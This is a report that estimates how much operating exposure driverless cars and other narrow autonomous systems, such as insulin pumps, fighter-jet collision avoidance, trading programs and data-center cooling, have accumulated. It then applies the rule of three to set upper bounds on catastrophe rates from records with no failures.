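Tesla owners have driven more than 8 billion miles using the company's driver-assistance software, Asianet Newsable reports. Those miles don't belong in the driverless record, because a person was responsible for watching the road and taking over. Adding them to Waymo's miles would make the record about 30 times longer.

The IIHS researchers identified 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles and 50 involving Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, but there are no mileage figures for either company. Estimating the miles from the crashes by assuming that these cars were as safe as Waymo's would be circular, because the mileage is needed to help determine whether they were.

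Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide also run robotaxis without anyone at the wheel, mainly in China, and a few companies have run driverless trucks. However large the total a company announces, its miles should count only if it separates driverless from supervised driving and publishes enough crash data for a comparison with human drivers.

Leaving these fleets out probably makes driverless cars look less tested than they are. If the omitted fleets had together driven as far as Waymo, the vehicle-years would double and the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would halve. Their effect on fleet-years could be greater, since five other fleets running for three years each would add 15, more than twice Waymo's total. But those years would count only if each fleet had enough cars on the road for a shared fault to cause a catastrophe.

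The table gives vehicle-years at 15 mph, with the range for 20 to 10 mph in brackets. Only the first row has both a definite mileage and a published comparison with human drivers.

| Fleet and period | Driverless miles | Vehicle-years | Fleet-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | 2,060 (1,550–3,100) | 5.8 since September 2020; 3.4 since January 2023; about 1 since mid-2025 | Company count, partly checked against California filings |
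| Waymo, through October 2026 | More than 300 million | More than 2,280 (1,710–3,420) | 6.2; 3.8; about 1.3 from the same starting dates | Statement by Alphabet's chief executive |
| Tesla, through early December 2026 | Unknown, perhaps as many as 10 million | Up to about 76 (57–114) | At most 0.9 since January 2026 | Company claim that may include supervised miles |
| Zoox and Cruise | Undisclosed | Unknown | Not counted | Crash reports without mileage |
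| Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide and driverless trucks | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | No comparable driverless mileage and crash data |

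## Counting the exposure of other narrow autonomous systems

Waymo's exposure was fairly easy to estimate because the company publishes its miles, which leaves only the average speed to work out. For most other narrow systems, the public information amounts to a launch date and a number of units that someone once mentioned, with nothing about how many hours those units ran. Some of the estimates here could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so each has a grade:

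- *Measured* means that somebody counted the thing and published the count.
- *Inferred* means a calculation from published figures, using assumptions stated in the text.
- *Guessed* means that at least one input has no published basis.

Each result takes the grade of its least reliable input, so multiplying a measured number of aircraft by a guessed number of flying hours gives a guess. All totals of system-years and fleet-years are this report's own calculations and run through June 2026, like the main figure for Waymo.

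### Estimating exposure from a start date and one count

Suppose a manufacturer launched a device *T* years ago and now has *N* units in use. Multiplying *N* by *T* would be right only if every unit had been running nonstop since the first day. Usually the number of units grew over time, and many units are switched off for part of the year. The estimate therefore needs two corrections:

system-years = *N* × *T* × *s* × *u*

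Here *s* corrects for growth, and *u* is the share of the year that a typical unit spends operating in its autonomous mode.

*s* depends on how the number of units grew. If the number grew in proportion to elapsed time raised to the power *k*, the total exposure is *N* × *T*/(*k* + 1), so *s* is 1/(*k* + 1). Steady growth (*k* = 1) gives one half. Growth with the square of time (*k* = 2), where most units arrive late, gives one third. For a product that has doubled its users every year for three years, *s* is 0.42. Not knowing the growth curve therefore seldom makes the exposure estimate wrong by more than a factor of three.

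The usage share *u* can matter far more. People wear an insulin pump day and night, so *u* is close to 1. A fighter jet flies for perhaps 200 hours a year, so its *u* is about 0.023. Counting calendar years for both would overstate the jet's exposure by a factor of about 44.

An exposure estimate also depends on what is being counted. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump runs on disposable pods that last up to three days, so one user uses about 122 a year. Mistaking annual pod sales for the number of users would overstate the exposure more than a hundredfold.

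### Insulin pumps as a worked case

An automated insulin pump gets readings from a glucose sensor, predicts the wearer's blood sugar and changes the dose without anyone's approval. Insulet's *Form 10-K* (2026) says that US and European regulators cleared the company's Omnipod 5 in 2022 and that it is now available in 19 countries. Wearers can add doses for meals or to correct high blood sugar, so the pump is only partly autonomous, but according to Insulet's *Omnipod® 5 Real‑World Evidence*, they spent nearly 94% of the time in automated mode.

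A competing pump, the MiniMed 780G, is a better worked example because there is a published user count. Its manufacturer, MiniMed, describes a study of 100,000 users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with data from August 2020 to August 2023. The method needs only a start date and one count, and the study provides both.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in August 2023 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
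| Growth before then | With the square of time | Steady | Steady |
| Users after then | Not counted | Stay at 100,000 | Keep growing at the same pace |
| Share of time in automated mode | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| System-years through June 2026 | 80,000 | 410,000 | 1.16 million |

The central value comes from three steps:

1. Steady growth to 100,000 users over three years gives 100,000 × 3 × ½ = 150,000 user-years.
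2. Another 2.9 years at 100,000 users adds 290,000, for a total of 440,000.
3. Taking 94% of this leaves about 410,000 system-years.

The 94% comes from Insulet's pump, because both products do the same job. The low case ends in August 2023 with the evidence, although the users presumably kept wearing their pumps. The high case doubles the number of users because the study covers only people whose data MiniMed had, and there may have been many more. But some of the 100,000 may have used the pump for only a few weeks of the study. The central value is inferred, and the range around it spans about a factor of 14.

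The number of Omnipod 5 users is a guess. Assuming four years at 94% automated use, an average of 200,000 users would give about 750,000 system-years. An average of 50,000 would give about 190,000, and 400,000 would give about 1.5 million.

These numbers are far larger than Waymo's roughly 2,060 vehicle-years, partly because pumps run all day and partly because a pump costs much less than a robotaxi, so companies can put many more of them into use.

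The evidence that insulin pumps outperform skilled people is weaker than one might expect from the exposure figures. Insulet's *RADIANT Trial* reports a randomized trial in which Omnipod 5 gave better glucose results than multiple daily injections, but the participants were children and adults with type 1 diabetes whose average blood sugar was too high at enrollment. Outperforming people who struggle to control their own blood sugar is medically useful, but it doesn't show that the pump doses better than a diabetes specialist would. Insulin pumps therefore remain provisional members of the class.

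A dosing error that reached 100,000 users at once would pass the main threshold if it seriously injured more than one in 2,000 of them. A single program does reach most users. *Insulet launches algorithm improvements for Omnipod 5 AID system in US* (Debbarma, 2026) reports that Insulet began distributing a new Omnipod 5 algorithm to new and existing users across the country in June 2026. Insulet had to issue a correction for certain Omnipod 5 pods the same year, so faults shared by many units do occur.

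### Collision avoidance in airliners and fighter jets

Airliners carry TCAS II, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports in a booklet that TCAS II went into full-time service in June 1990 and that about 25,000 units operate worldwide. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Appreciating Value*, repeats this figure as current in November 2011.

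An advocate of narrow systems would want to include the TCAS record because both its exposure and its safety benefit are large. If the number of units grew steadily to 25,000 by mid-2011 and has not grown since, equipped aircraft have accumulated about 640,000 calendar years. At a guessed average of 2,000 flying hours a year, that is about 145,000 system-years. According to safety studies that the FAA describes, TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than 10% of the number that would occur without it.

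But TCAS II fails the test for autonomy because it gives advice and the pilots fly the maneuver. The FAA has seen pilots ignore the advice, respond late or turn the wrong way, and in the 2002 collision at Überlingen one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the TCAS II advice. The record therefore reflects the performance of both the software and the pilots. A catastrophe is easy to imagine, since the FAA says that TCAS II can itself induce a near mid-air collision, and two airliners may carry hundreds of people. The final table includes TCAS II for comparison only.

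The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a better candidate. It performs one maneuver without anyone's approval. When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, it takes control, pulls the jet up and then returns control to the pilot. Defence Blog notes that the pilot doesn't need to do anything and may be unconscious, although the pilot can override the system.

The case that automatic ground collision avoidance outperforms people is fairly strong. Highly trained US Air Force pilots flew F-16s into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

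Each save is a case where the Air Force judged that a trained pilot was about to crash. A count of saves can't show how often the system pulls up when it shouldn't, or fails to pull up when it should. Flight tests help with the second of these, and Air Combat Command reports that the developers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

Those 1,670 pull-ups also show why time isn't always the right measure of exposure. Flying hours are the right unit for unnecessary pull-ups, which can happen at any moment of a flight. But the system can fail to pull up only when a jet is heading for the ground, so those failures are best measured against the number of such emergencies.

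By 2016 the Air Force had Auto GCAS on more than 600 F-16s, according to Air Combat Command. Assuming a gradual rollout from September 2014 and no growth after 2016, those aircraft have accumulated about 6,500 aircraft-years of calendar time. At 200 flying hours per aircraft per year, that is only about 150 system-years of flight.

The Air Force began putting the system on its F-35A jets in 2019. Asia Times quotes an official as saying 92% of the F-35As in the Air Force and Air National Guard had loaded software that supports it by July 28, apparently in 2020. If an average of 350 jets had the system over seven years, which is my guess, they add about 55 system-years, for a total of roughly 200. The exposure should rise a lot, since Weber says the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

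A single fighter carries one or two people, so a catastrophe would probably need either a crash into a crowd or a fault shared by several aircraft. If an F-35 costs roughly $80 million, losing 13 to the same software error at about the same time would pass the main threshold, and losing two would pass the lower one.

### Automated trading

Trading programs place orders faster than any person can follow. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, has the best official count of them, although it counts firms rather than programs. National authorities in 18 European countries received notifications of algorithmic trading from 246 firms in their own jurisdictions. They also received 911 notifications for the venues where firms traded, or about four venues per firm. The lower figure is the right one for counting deployments, because a firm that connects the same software to four exchanges still has one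 system.

The 246 firms include some that shouldn't count. ESMA's legal definition covers any system that makes decisions at some stage of generating, routing or executing orders. A pension fund may decide to sell a million shares and let a program choose the timing. The program meets the definition even though people made the main decision. High-frequency trading has a stricter definition. The firm must also use infrastructure built for speed and send messages at a high rate, and the system must handle at least one stage of an order, such as routing or execution, with no human intervention. High-frequency trading made up about 60% of share trading on the venues that gave ESMA data for 2018 and 2019.

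The count also leaves out firms that trade through another firm's connection, because only members of trading venues have to notify the authorities. It doesn't cover Britain or the United States either.

It seems reasonable to treat each firm as one unit, since a firm usually sets limits on its total losses. European stock exchanges are open for about 8.5 hours on 250 days a year, or 24% of the time. The period from January 2018, when the current EU rules took effect, through June 2026 is 8.5 years. If all 246 firms traded throughout, they built up about 2,090 fleet-years, or about 510 system-years counting only the hours when exchanges were open.

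Most of these firms probably couldn't lose a billion dollars before something stopped them, so their years don't count toward the main threshold. There is no public list of loss limits. If one firm in ten could lose that much, which is a pure guess, the exposure falls to 25 deployments, about 210 fleet-years and about 50 system-years. If five firms could, it falls to 40 fleet-years.

How well the programs trade is harder to judge than how fast they trade. Fortune (2015) reports that the trading firm Virtu Financial had only one day of losses in five years, which no human trader could plausibly match. But Virtu earned its money by collecting tiny margins on millions of trades a day, about half of which made no profit. Its record is good evidence that the programs make markets with superhuman speed and consistency, but poor evidence that they judge prices better than people do. The record may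 also not be typical, since the figure came out when Virtu was about to sell shares to the public, and firms whose programs lose money most days don't advertise it.

A runaway program could lose a firm more than $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 was smaller, but at more than $400 million it passed the lower threshold. (Knight was an American firm, so anyone who adds its loss to the record must also add American trading hours.)

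Many programs could also fail together. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that shared inputs and similar objectives may lead to correlated behavior and feedback loops, even when each firm follows sound practice. For that kind of failure, exposure should be counted for the whole market, so 25 firms running for 8.5 years provide 8.5 years of evidence rather than 210.

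### Cooling in Google's data centers

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centers. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations. In August 2018 the companies announced in DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system now controlled the cooling directly.

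According to the announcement, as quoted by ITWeb, the system collects data from thousands of sensors every five minutes and feeds them to neural networks. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the actions that use the least energy within safety constraints. The system is clearly autonomous, although a local control system checks its actions and human operators supervise it.

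MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier version cut energy use in the cooling systems by about 40%. If the baseline was how Google's engineers had been running the equipment, the system greatly improved on the work of skilled people. But the figure is Google's own, and it comes from the years when managers could reject bad suggestions.

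MIT Technology Review refers to "several" data centers and DeepMind to "multiple" ones, so any number of sites is a guess. Five sites running continuously since August 2018 would give about 40 system-years, if Google still uses the system. Two sites running for one year would give two system-years, and 20 sites running for the whole period would give about 160. The whole project counts as one deployment, with at most 7.9 fleet-years.

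A failure here would be unlikely to hurt anyone directly. A catastrophe would most plausibly occur if a shared error overheated several data centers at once and took down services that other businesses depend on. Losses could then exceed $1 billion, but only if the local checks and the operators also failed.

### Diagnostic devices, air defense and drones

Three other types of system belong in the inventory, but any number of system-years for them would be close to meaningless.

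*Autonomous diagnostic devices* reach a medical finding without a doctor reading the image. The best-known example is IDx-DR, which US regulators authorized in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Exposure should be counted in patients examined rather than operating time, because such a device may be idle for most of the day. Showing that these devices outperform experts is difficult because trials usually treat expert readings as the correct answer, so any disagreement counts as the device's error. The most likely disaster is a software fault that makes many clinics miss disease for months, a slow harm that is difficult to classify as a single event.

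*Air and missile defense systems* such as the Patriot missile battery and the Phalanx ship gun can fire without an operator approving each shot. They react much faster than people, but it is far less clear that they identify targets better. Armed forces have run some since the 1980s, so an advocate could claim thousands of installation-years.

The exposure depends largely on how much of that time the systems spent in automatic mode, which armed forces have good reasons to keep secret. A hypothetical force with 200 installations in service for 40 years would have 8,000 installation-years. Its exposure would be 800 system-years if the automatic mode was on 10% of the time, but only eight if it was on 0.1% of the time.

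Even those hours may overstate the evidence. The relevant catastrophe is shooting down an airliner, which can happen only when one is within range, so a ship in an empty stretch of ocean adds hours but little exposure. A count that includes Patriot's automatic hours must also include its friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

*Autonomous drones* include weapons that search for targets by themselves and small aircraft that deliver packages. An armed drone could cause a catastrophe by mistakenly attacking a crowd, and a delivery drone by bringing down an airliner. We lack a fair comparison of either kind with skilled people doing the same job. A drone from the University of Zurich beat human champions at racing in 2023, but a small racing drone on a closed course has little chance of hurting more than 50 people. The drones with the best evidence of superhuman skill therefore don't seem to be the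 ones that could do the most harm.

### Rule-based and learned systems

Some of these systems are rule-based, meaning that engineers write down how inputs lead to actions. In others, which are learned, training on data determines at least part of that relationship, and nobody may be able to predict exactly what the system will do with an unusual input. TCAS II and Auto GCAS are rule-based. So are the insulin pumps, since engineers designed their dosing algorithms, although some settings adapt to the wearer. Google's cooling system and much of the software in driverless cars are learned.

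Trading falls in between. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes a 2022 survey of several Dutch high-frequency trading firms. At those firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. The models typically used hundreds or thousands of inputs to predict a price, often only moments ahead. The program's response to the prediction was hard-coded, for example "if the price is about to rise, send a buy order". A wrong prediction could therefore lead to bad orders, but not to a new type of action.

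AFM found no firm using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, but its 2026 study describes self-learning models that adjust how quickly a large order goes to market. AFM says the surveyed firms may not be typical, but if they are, trading programs that learn their own actions have a record of only a few years.

Almost all of the system-years in the inventory come from rule-based systems, partly because these systems are older. TCAS II had been in service for 28 years when Google gave a learned system control of its cooling. Regulators can also inspect written rules and test them case by case, which makes it easier to approve a system for everybody at once. Congress required TCAS II on larger passenger aircraft, but no comparable law requires anyone to install a neural network. Learned systems also tend to start out only making recommendations,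 as the cooling system did, and those years don't count as autonomous.

The biggest reason is probably the kind of product. The learned systems here run in a handful of data centers, some trading firms and a few thousand expensive cars, while the insulin algorithms run in cheap devices that hundreds of thousands of people wear all day. The pumps are no older than Waymo's public service, so "older automation" refers to their engineering approach, not their age.

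If ten of the 25 large firms have used learned price predictions since the start of 2022, which is another guess, the learned part of trading has 45 fleet-years and about 11 system-years. Adding the cooling system brings the total for learned systems to about 50 system-years, compared with 1.16 million for the whole autonomous inventory. Adding Waymo raises the learned total to about 2,100.

Anyone who uses the pumps' million system-years as evidence about narrow AI in general has to explain why a hand-designed dosing rule is relevant to a neural network. The pumps have a long record because they do one simple thing in a way that engineers understand, and that record is mostly evidence about similar systems.

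The gap is much smaller in the other two units. Learned systems account for about a fifth of the fleet-years and a third of the deployments, although both shares depend heavily on the guesses about trading. Removing the pumps from the inventory cuts the system-years by more than 99.9% but the fleet-years by only about 4%.

The table gives central values, with ranges in brackets where the inputs allow one. Totals are rounded.

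| System | Method | System-years | Fleet-years | Deployments | Grade of system-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G insulin pump (Europe, Middle East, Africa) | Rules | 410,000 (80,000–1.16 million) | 5.9 | 1 | Inferred |
| Omnipod 5 insulin pump | Rules | 750,000 (190,000–1.5 million) | 4 | 1 | Guessed |
| Auto GCAS on US F-16s and F-35s | Rules | 200 (150–310) | 19 | 2 | Guessed |
| Automated trading in 18 European countries | Both | 50 (10–510) | 210 (40–2,090) | 25 (5–246) | Guessed |
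| Google's data-center cooling | Learned | 40 (2–160) | 7.9 (1–7.9) | 1 | Guessed |
| Diagnostic devices, air defense, drones | Both | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | None |
| **Total, autonomous systems other than cars** | Both | **1.16 million** | **250** | **30** | Guessed |
| Total without insulin pumps | Both | 290 | 240 | 28 | Guessed |
| Total without rule-based systems | Learned | 50 | 53 | 11 | Guessed |
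| For comparison: TCAS II, which pilots carry out | Rules | 145,000 | 36 | 1 shared standard | Guessed |

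## Calculating an upper bound when nothing has happened

The textbook formula for a margin of error doesn't work when no failures have been observed. It takes the observed share of failures plus or minus about two standard errors, which are calculated from that same share. With no failures, the result is zero plus or minus zero, which would mean that failure is impossible. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency-medicine journal, notes that studies with no adverse events often don't report an interval.

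The rule of three, the shortcut of dividing 3 by the exposure, avoids this problem. It also works for separate trials, such as operations, flights or deployments. If none of *n* independent trials has failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability per trial is about 3/*n*.

### Where the three comes from

Let *p* be the chance that a single trial fails. The chance that none of *n* independent trials fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

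1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 2.996.
4. Round 2.996 up to 3 and divide by *n*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When exposure is measured in time or distance, the chance of a clean record is exp(−*rT*), where *r* is the catastrophe rate and *T* is the total exposure. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives *rT* = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*. This version doesn't assume that the rate is small, and the only approximation is rounding 2.996 to 3.

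The multiplier depends on the confidence level. It is 2.30 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.10) for 90% and 4.61 for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore raises the bound by about half without any change in the record. These are all one-sided bounds. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, and its upper end after no events is 3.69/*T*.

With few trials, 3/*n* is too high, and the exact bound, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better. It comes from taking the *n*th root in step 1.

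| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

So 20 deployments without a catastrophe give a bound of 13.9%, not 15%. Richard Browne proposes 3/(*n* + 1.7) as a shortcut in Browne and Eddings's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), a set of letters and responses in a statistics journal. Browne misstates the exact formula by writing 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, and Robert Winkler corrects him in a reply. With that error, the bound for 20 deployments would be 0.26%, more than 50 times too low.

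### A rule from medicine

The usual source for the rule is "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality. T. A. Louis had published on the same problem in 1981.

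Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell another of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. So 167 patients are too few to tell whether the new agent is much safer or considerably more dangerous.

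Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, a new technique for which some surgeons were claiming zero mortality. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for a series of about 750 to 12 in 100 for a series of about 25 (series sizes are own arithmetic). They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis on the basis of a single study.

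The surgeons were in much the same position as an advocate for narrow AI systems. Their technology was new, its results so far were good, and nobody had yet seen the disaster it might cause. But they had an advantage, because each operation was a separate trial on a separate patient, whereas thousands of uses of an AI system can depend on one program.

### What the bound means and what it doesn't

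Wesley Eddings, in his letter alongside Browne's, suggests a way to express the bound without mentioning confidence. A clean record is certain if the true rate is zero and has a 5% chance if the rate is at the bound, so it is one twentieth as likely at the bound as at zero.

A fleet whose true rate is exactly at the bound has a one in twenty chance of a clean record, so if 20 companies each ran such a fleet, we should expect one clean record. The true rate can therefore be higher than the bound, although Eypasch and colleagues describe the bound as a good estimate of the worst case compatible with the data.

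People often mistake the upper bound, 3/*n*, for the best estimate of the risk. The rate that best fits a clean record is zero, as Winkler and colleagues point out, but zero is a poor basis for decisions. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* considers a hospital that stops monitoring the hearts of certain low-risk patients and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk is probably low, but 100 patients can't show that it is zero, and the upper bound is still 3%.

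For example, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it has had none in any of them. Although the estimates are identical, the upper bounds calculated here from Waymo's mileage differ.

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
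| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the bound is well below the human rate, so the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better. In Atlanta, the bound is above the human rate, and a fleet no better than average human drivers could easily have had the same clean record. Austin is borderline, since the two-sided multiplier of 3.69 would put its bound at about 0.18, slightly above the human rate. Treating the bound as an estimate would make Waymo's cars look almost eight times as dangerous in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, when the bounds differ only because the cars have driven less in Atlanta.

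Using the bound as an estimate isn't always cautious either. In medical screening, overstating the false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. The newborn daughter of a co-author of the 2002 article was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was less than 2%. With the authors' own judgment of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was about 5%.

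The 95% describes how the method performs over many records. The other common mistake is to read it as the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. *Chapter 3 Statistical Inference*, a teaching text, explains that such statements are about the data and the procedure, not the probability of particular values of the rate. A simulation by Decision Science News generates many clean runs that end at the first defect and calculates a bound from each. About 95% of the bounds are above the true defect rate. When the simulation stops the runs halfway to the first defect, almost all of the bounds are above the true rate.

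Suppose a chess engine and an insulin pump have each run for 100 system-years without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound, about 0.03 catastrophes per system-year, because it uses only the count and the exposure. This does not mean there is a 5% chance that the chess engine causes more than three catastrophes a century, since we know it has no way to cause any.

There is a special case in which the mistake does little damage. In 1997 B. D. Jovanovic and P. S. Levy asked what happens if we begin by treating every value of *p* from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, there is then a 95% probability that *p* lies below about 3/(*n* + 1). For the 167 patients this is 1.786%, compared with 1.796% from the original rule. But the starting assumption is strange, since it gives even odds that the contrast agent harms more than half of the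 people who receive it. (More realistic starting beliefs can change the answer a lot.)

Both misreadings persist. *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, a column about medical language, says that if an event doesn't occur in a study of 100 people, there is "up to a 3% chance of seeing it in practice". This omits the 95% confidence level and presents the bound as certain. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* (Hanley, 2026), written more than 40 years after Hanley's paper with Lippman-Hand, says that people still often misinterpret confidence intervals despite all the warnings.

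### Waymo's record in three units

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles give an upper bound of about 1.1 catastrophes per 100 million miles. The central estimate of 2,060 vehicle-years gives a bound of 1.5 catastrophes per 1,000 vehicle-years, and the range of 1,550 to 3,100 vehicle-years gives bounds between 1 and 2.

The 5.8 fleet-years since September 2020, rounded up to six, would give an upper bound of 0.5 catastrophes per fleet-year, or one every two years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the IIHS study used driverless miles from 2021 onward, which fits a 2020 start but doesn't confirm the month.

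The fleet took about 2.4 years to drive its first million miles, so roughly 40% of the fleet-years account for less than 0.4% of the miles. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) counts two collisions in those miles that people would typically report to the police. The bound rises to 0.9 per fleet-year if we count only the 3.4 fleet-years since January 2023, and to 3 if we count only the one or so since mid-2025.

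The bounds of 1.1 catastrophes per 100 million miles and 3 per fleet-year differ mostly because of the size of the unit. Waymo added about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of about 204 million a year. At that pace, 1.1 catastrophes per 100 million miles would mean more than two a year. This is close to the bound for the latest fleet-year because Waymo drove most of its miles in that year. The bound of 0.5 is lower only because the years with about three cars on the road count as much as the year with 1,300.

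### The whole inventory

Adding Waymo to the other autonomous systems gives about 1.16 million system-years, 250 fleet-years and 31 deployments. If none of these systems has caused an event above the main threshold, the bounds are:

- 2.6 catastrophes per million system-years, or one every 390,000;
- 0.012 per fleet-year, or one every 84;
- 9.2% of deployments, using the exact formula.

Without the insulin pumps, only 2,350 system-years remain, and the upper bound rises about 500-fold, to 1.3 catastrophes per 1,000 system-years. Including the pumps can hide a high risk from driverless cars, much as including chess engines would. If driverless cars caused 1.5 catastrophes per 1,000 vehicle-years, the upper bound from their own record, and the pumps caused none, the average over the whole inventory would be only 2.6 per million system-years.

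The bound per fleet-year depends on the guess that 25 European trading firms could each lose $1 billion. If only five could, the total falls to about 83 fleet-years and the bound triples to 0.036. The number of deployments also falls, to 11, which raises the bound on the share that cause a catastrophe to 24%. With the original guess, 12 of the deployments are learned systems, and the bound on that share for those alone is 22%.

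Even 9.2% is a high upper bound, since it allows about one in 11 system types to cause a catastrophe. It also covers only about as much service as the existing types have had, so a deployment that has run for four years without a catastrophe may still cause one in its fifth.

### What one or two disputed events do

The upper bound can still be calculated if a disputed event, such as a slow dosing fault, counts as a catastrophe. With *m* expected events, the chance of seeing none is exp(−*m*) and the chance of seeing exactly one is *m* × exp(−*m*). The 95% bound after one event is the value of *m* that makes these two chances add up to 5%, which is 4.74. After two events, the sum also includes the chance of seeing exactly two, and the bound is 6.30.

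| Events in the record | 90% multiplier | 95% multiplier | 99% multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| One | 3.89 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| Two | 5.32 | 6.30 | 8.41 |

Most rows in the next table come from dividing the 95% multipliers by the exposure. The rows for deployments instead use the exact calculation for a small number of trials.

| Record and unit | Exposure | Bound with no events | With one | With two |
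|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, per 100 million miles | 271.3 million miles | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Waymo, per 1,000 vehicle-years | 2,060 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Waymo, per fleet-year since September 2020 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Waymo, per fleet-year since mid-2025 | About 1 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Whole inventory, per million system-years | 1.16 million | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Inventory without insulin pumps, per 1,000 system-years | 2,350 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
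| Whole inventory, per fleet-year | 250 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Whole inventory, share of deployments | 31 | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| Learned systems, share of deployments | 12 | 22% | 34% | 44% |

One event raises the 95% bound by 58%, and two events roughly double it. Uncertainty about exposure often matters more, since estimates for some systems could be wrong by a factor of ten. Finding out how many hours the systems ran may therefore be more useful than a long argument about a single borderline accident.

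Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, which passed the lower threshold, shows why an event from outside the inventory must be counted together with the exposure it came from. If none of the European trading firms in the inventory has had such a loss, their 210 fleet-years give a bound of 0.014 per fleet-year at the lower threshold. Adding Knight's loss alone raises the bound to 0.023. Also adding about 120 fleet-years of American trading, which a dozen firms would accumulate in ten years, brings it back to 0.014. If the American record is longer than that and contains no other loss of this size, adding it together with Knight's loss puts the bound slightly below 0.014.

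### Concorde before and after its crash

Until July 2000, the supersonic airliner Concorde had a clean record, and people considered it one of the world's safest planes, as CBS News' *Concorde Has Good Safety Record* reported. On 25 July, one crashed near Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000*.

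Five days later, Don Phillips of the *Washington Post* wrote that, statistically, the crash had turned Concorde from the safest plane on earth into the most dangerous. A reader reposted his article in Boomer's *Concorde Safety Thoughts* (2000), a travel forum discussion. The industry's standard measure is the number of aircraft damaged beyond repair per million flights. Boeing's figure for Concorde rose from zero to 11.64, the worst of any jetliner then flying.

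Concorde's safety record had seemed long because people counted it in years. Phillips wrote that Concorde had flown for more than three decades without a crash, but there were very few Concordes and they didn't fly much. John Purvis, Boeing's former safety chief, told him that the whole fleet had made fewer than 80,000 takeoffs and landings. The Boeing 737 fleet flew more hours in a week than Concordes had ever flown. Purvis also attributed part of the good record to special maintenance and outstanding crews.

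AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* likewise gives one fatal event in 0.08 million flights. Using 80,000 flights for the day before the crash and the day after it, the rates are:

| | Fatal accidents | Best-fitting rate, per million flights | 95% upper bound, per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| After the crash | 1 | 12.5 | 59 |

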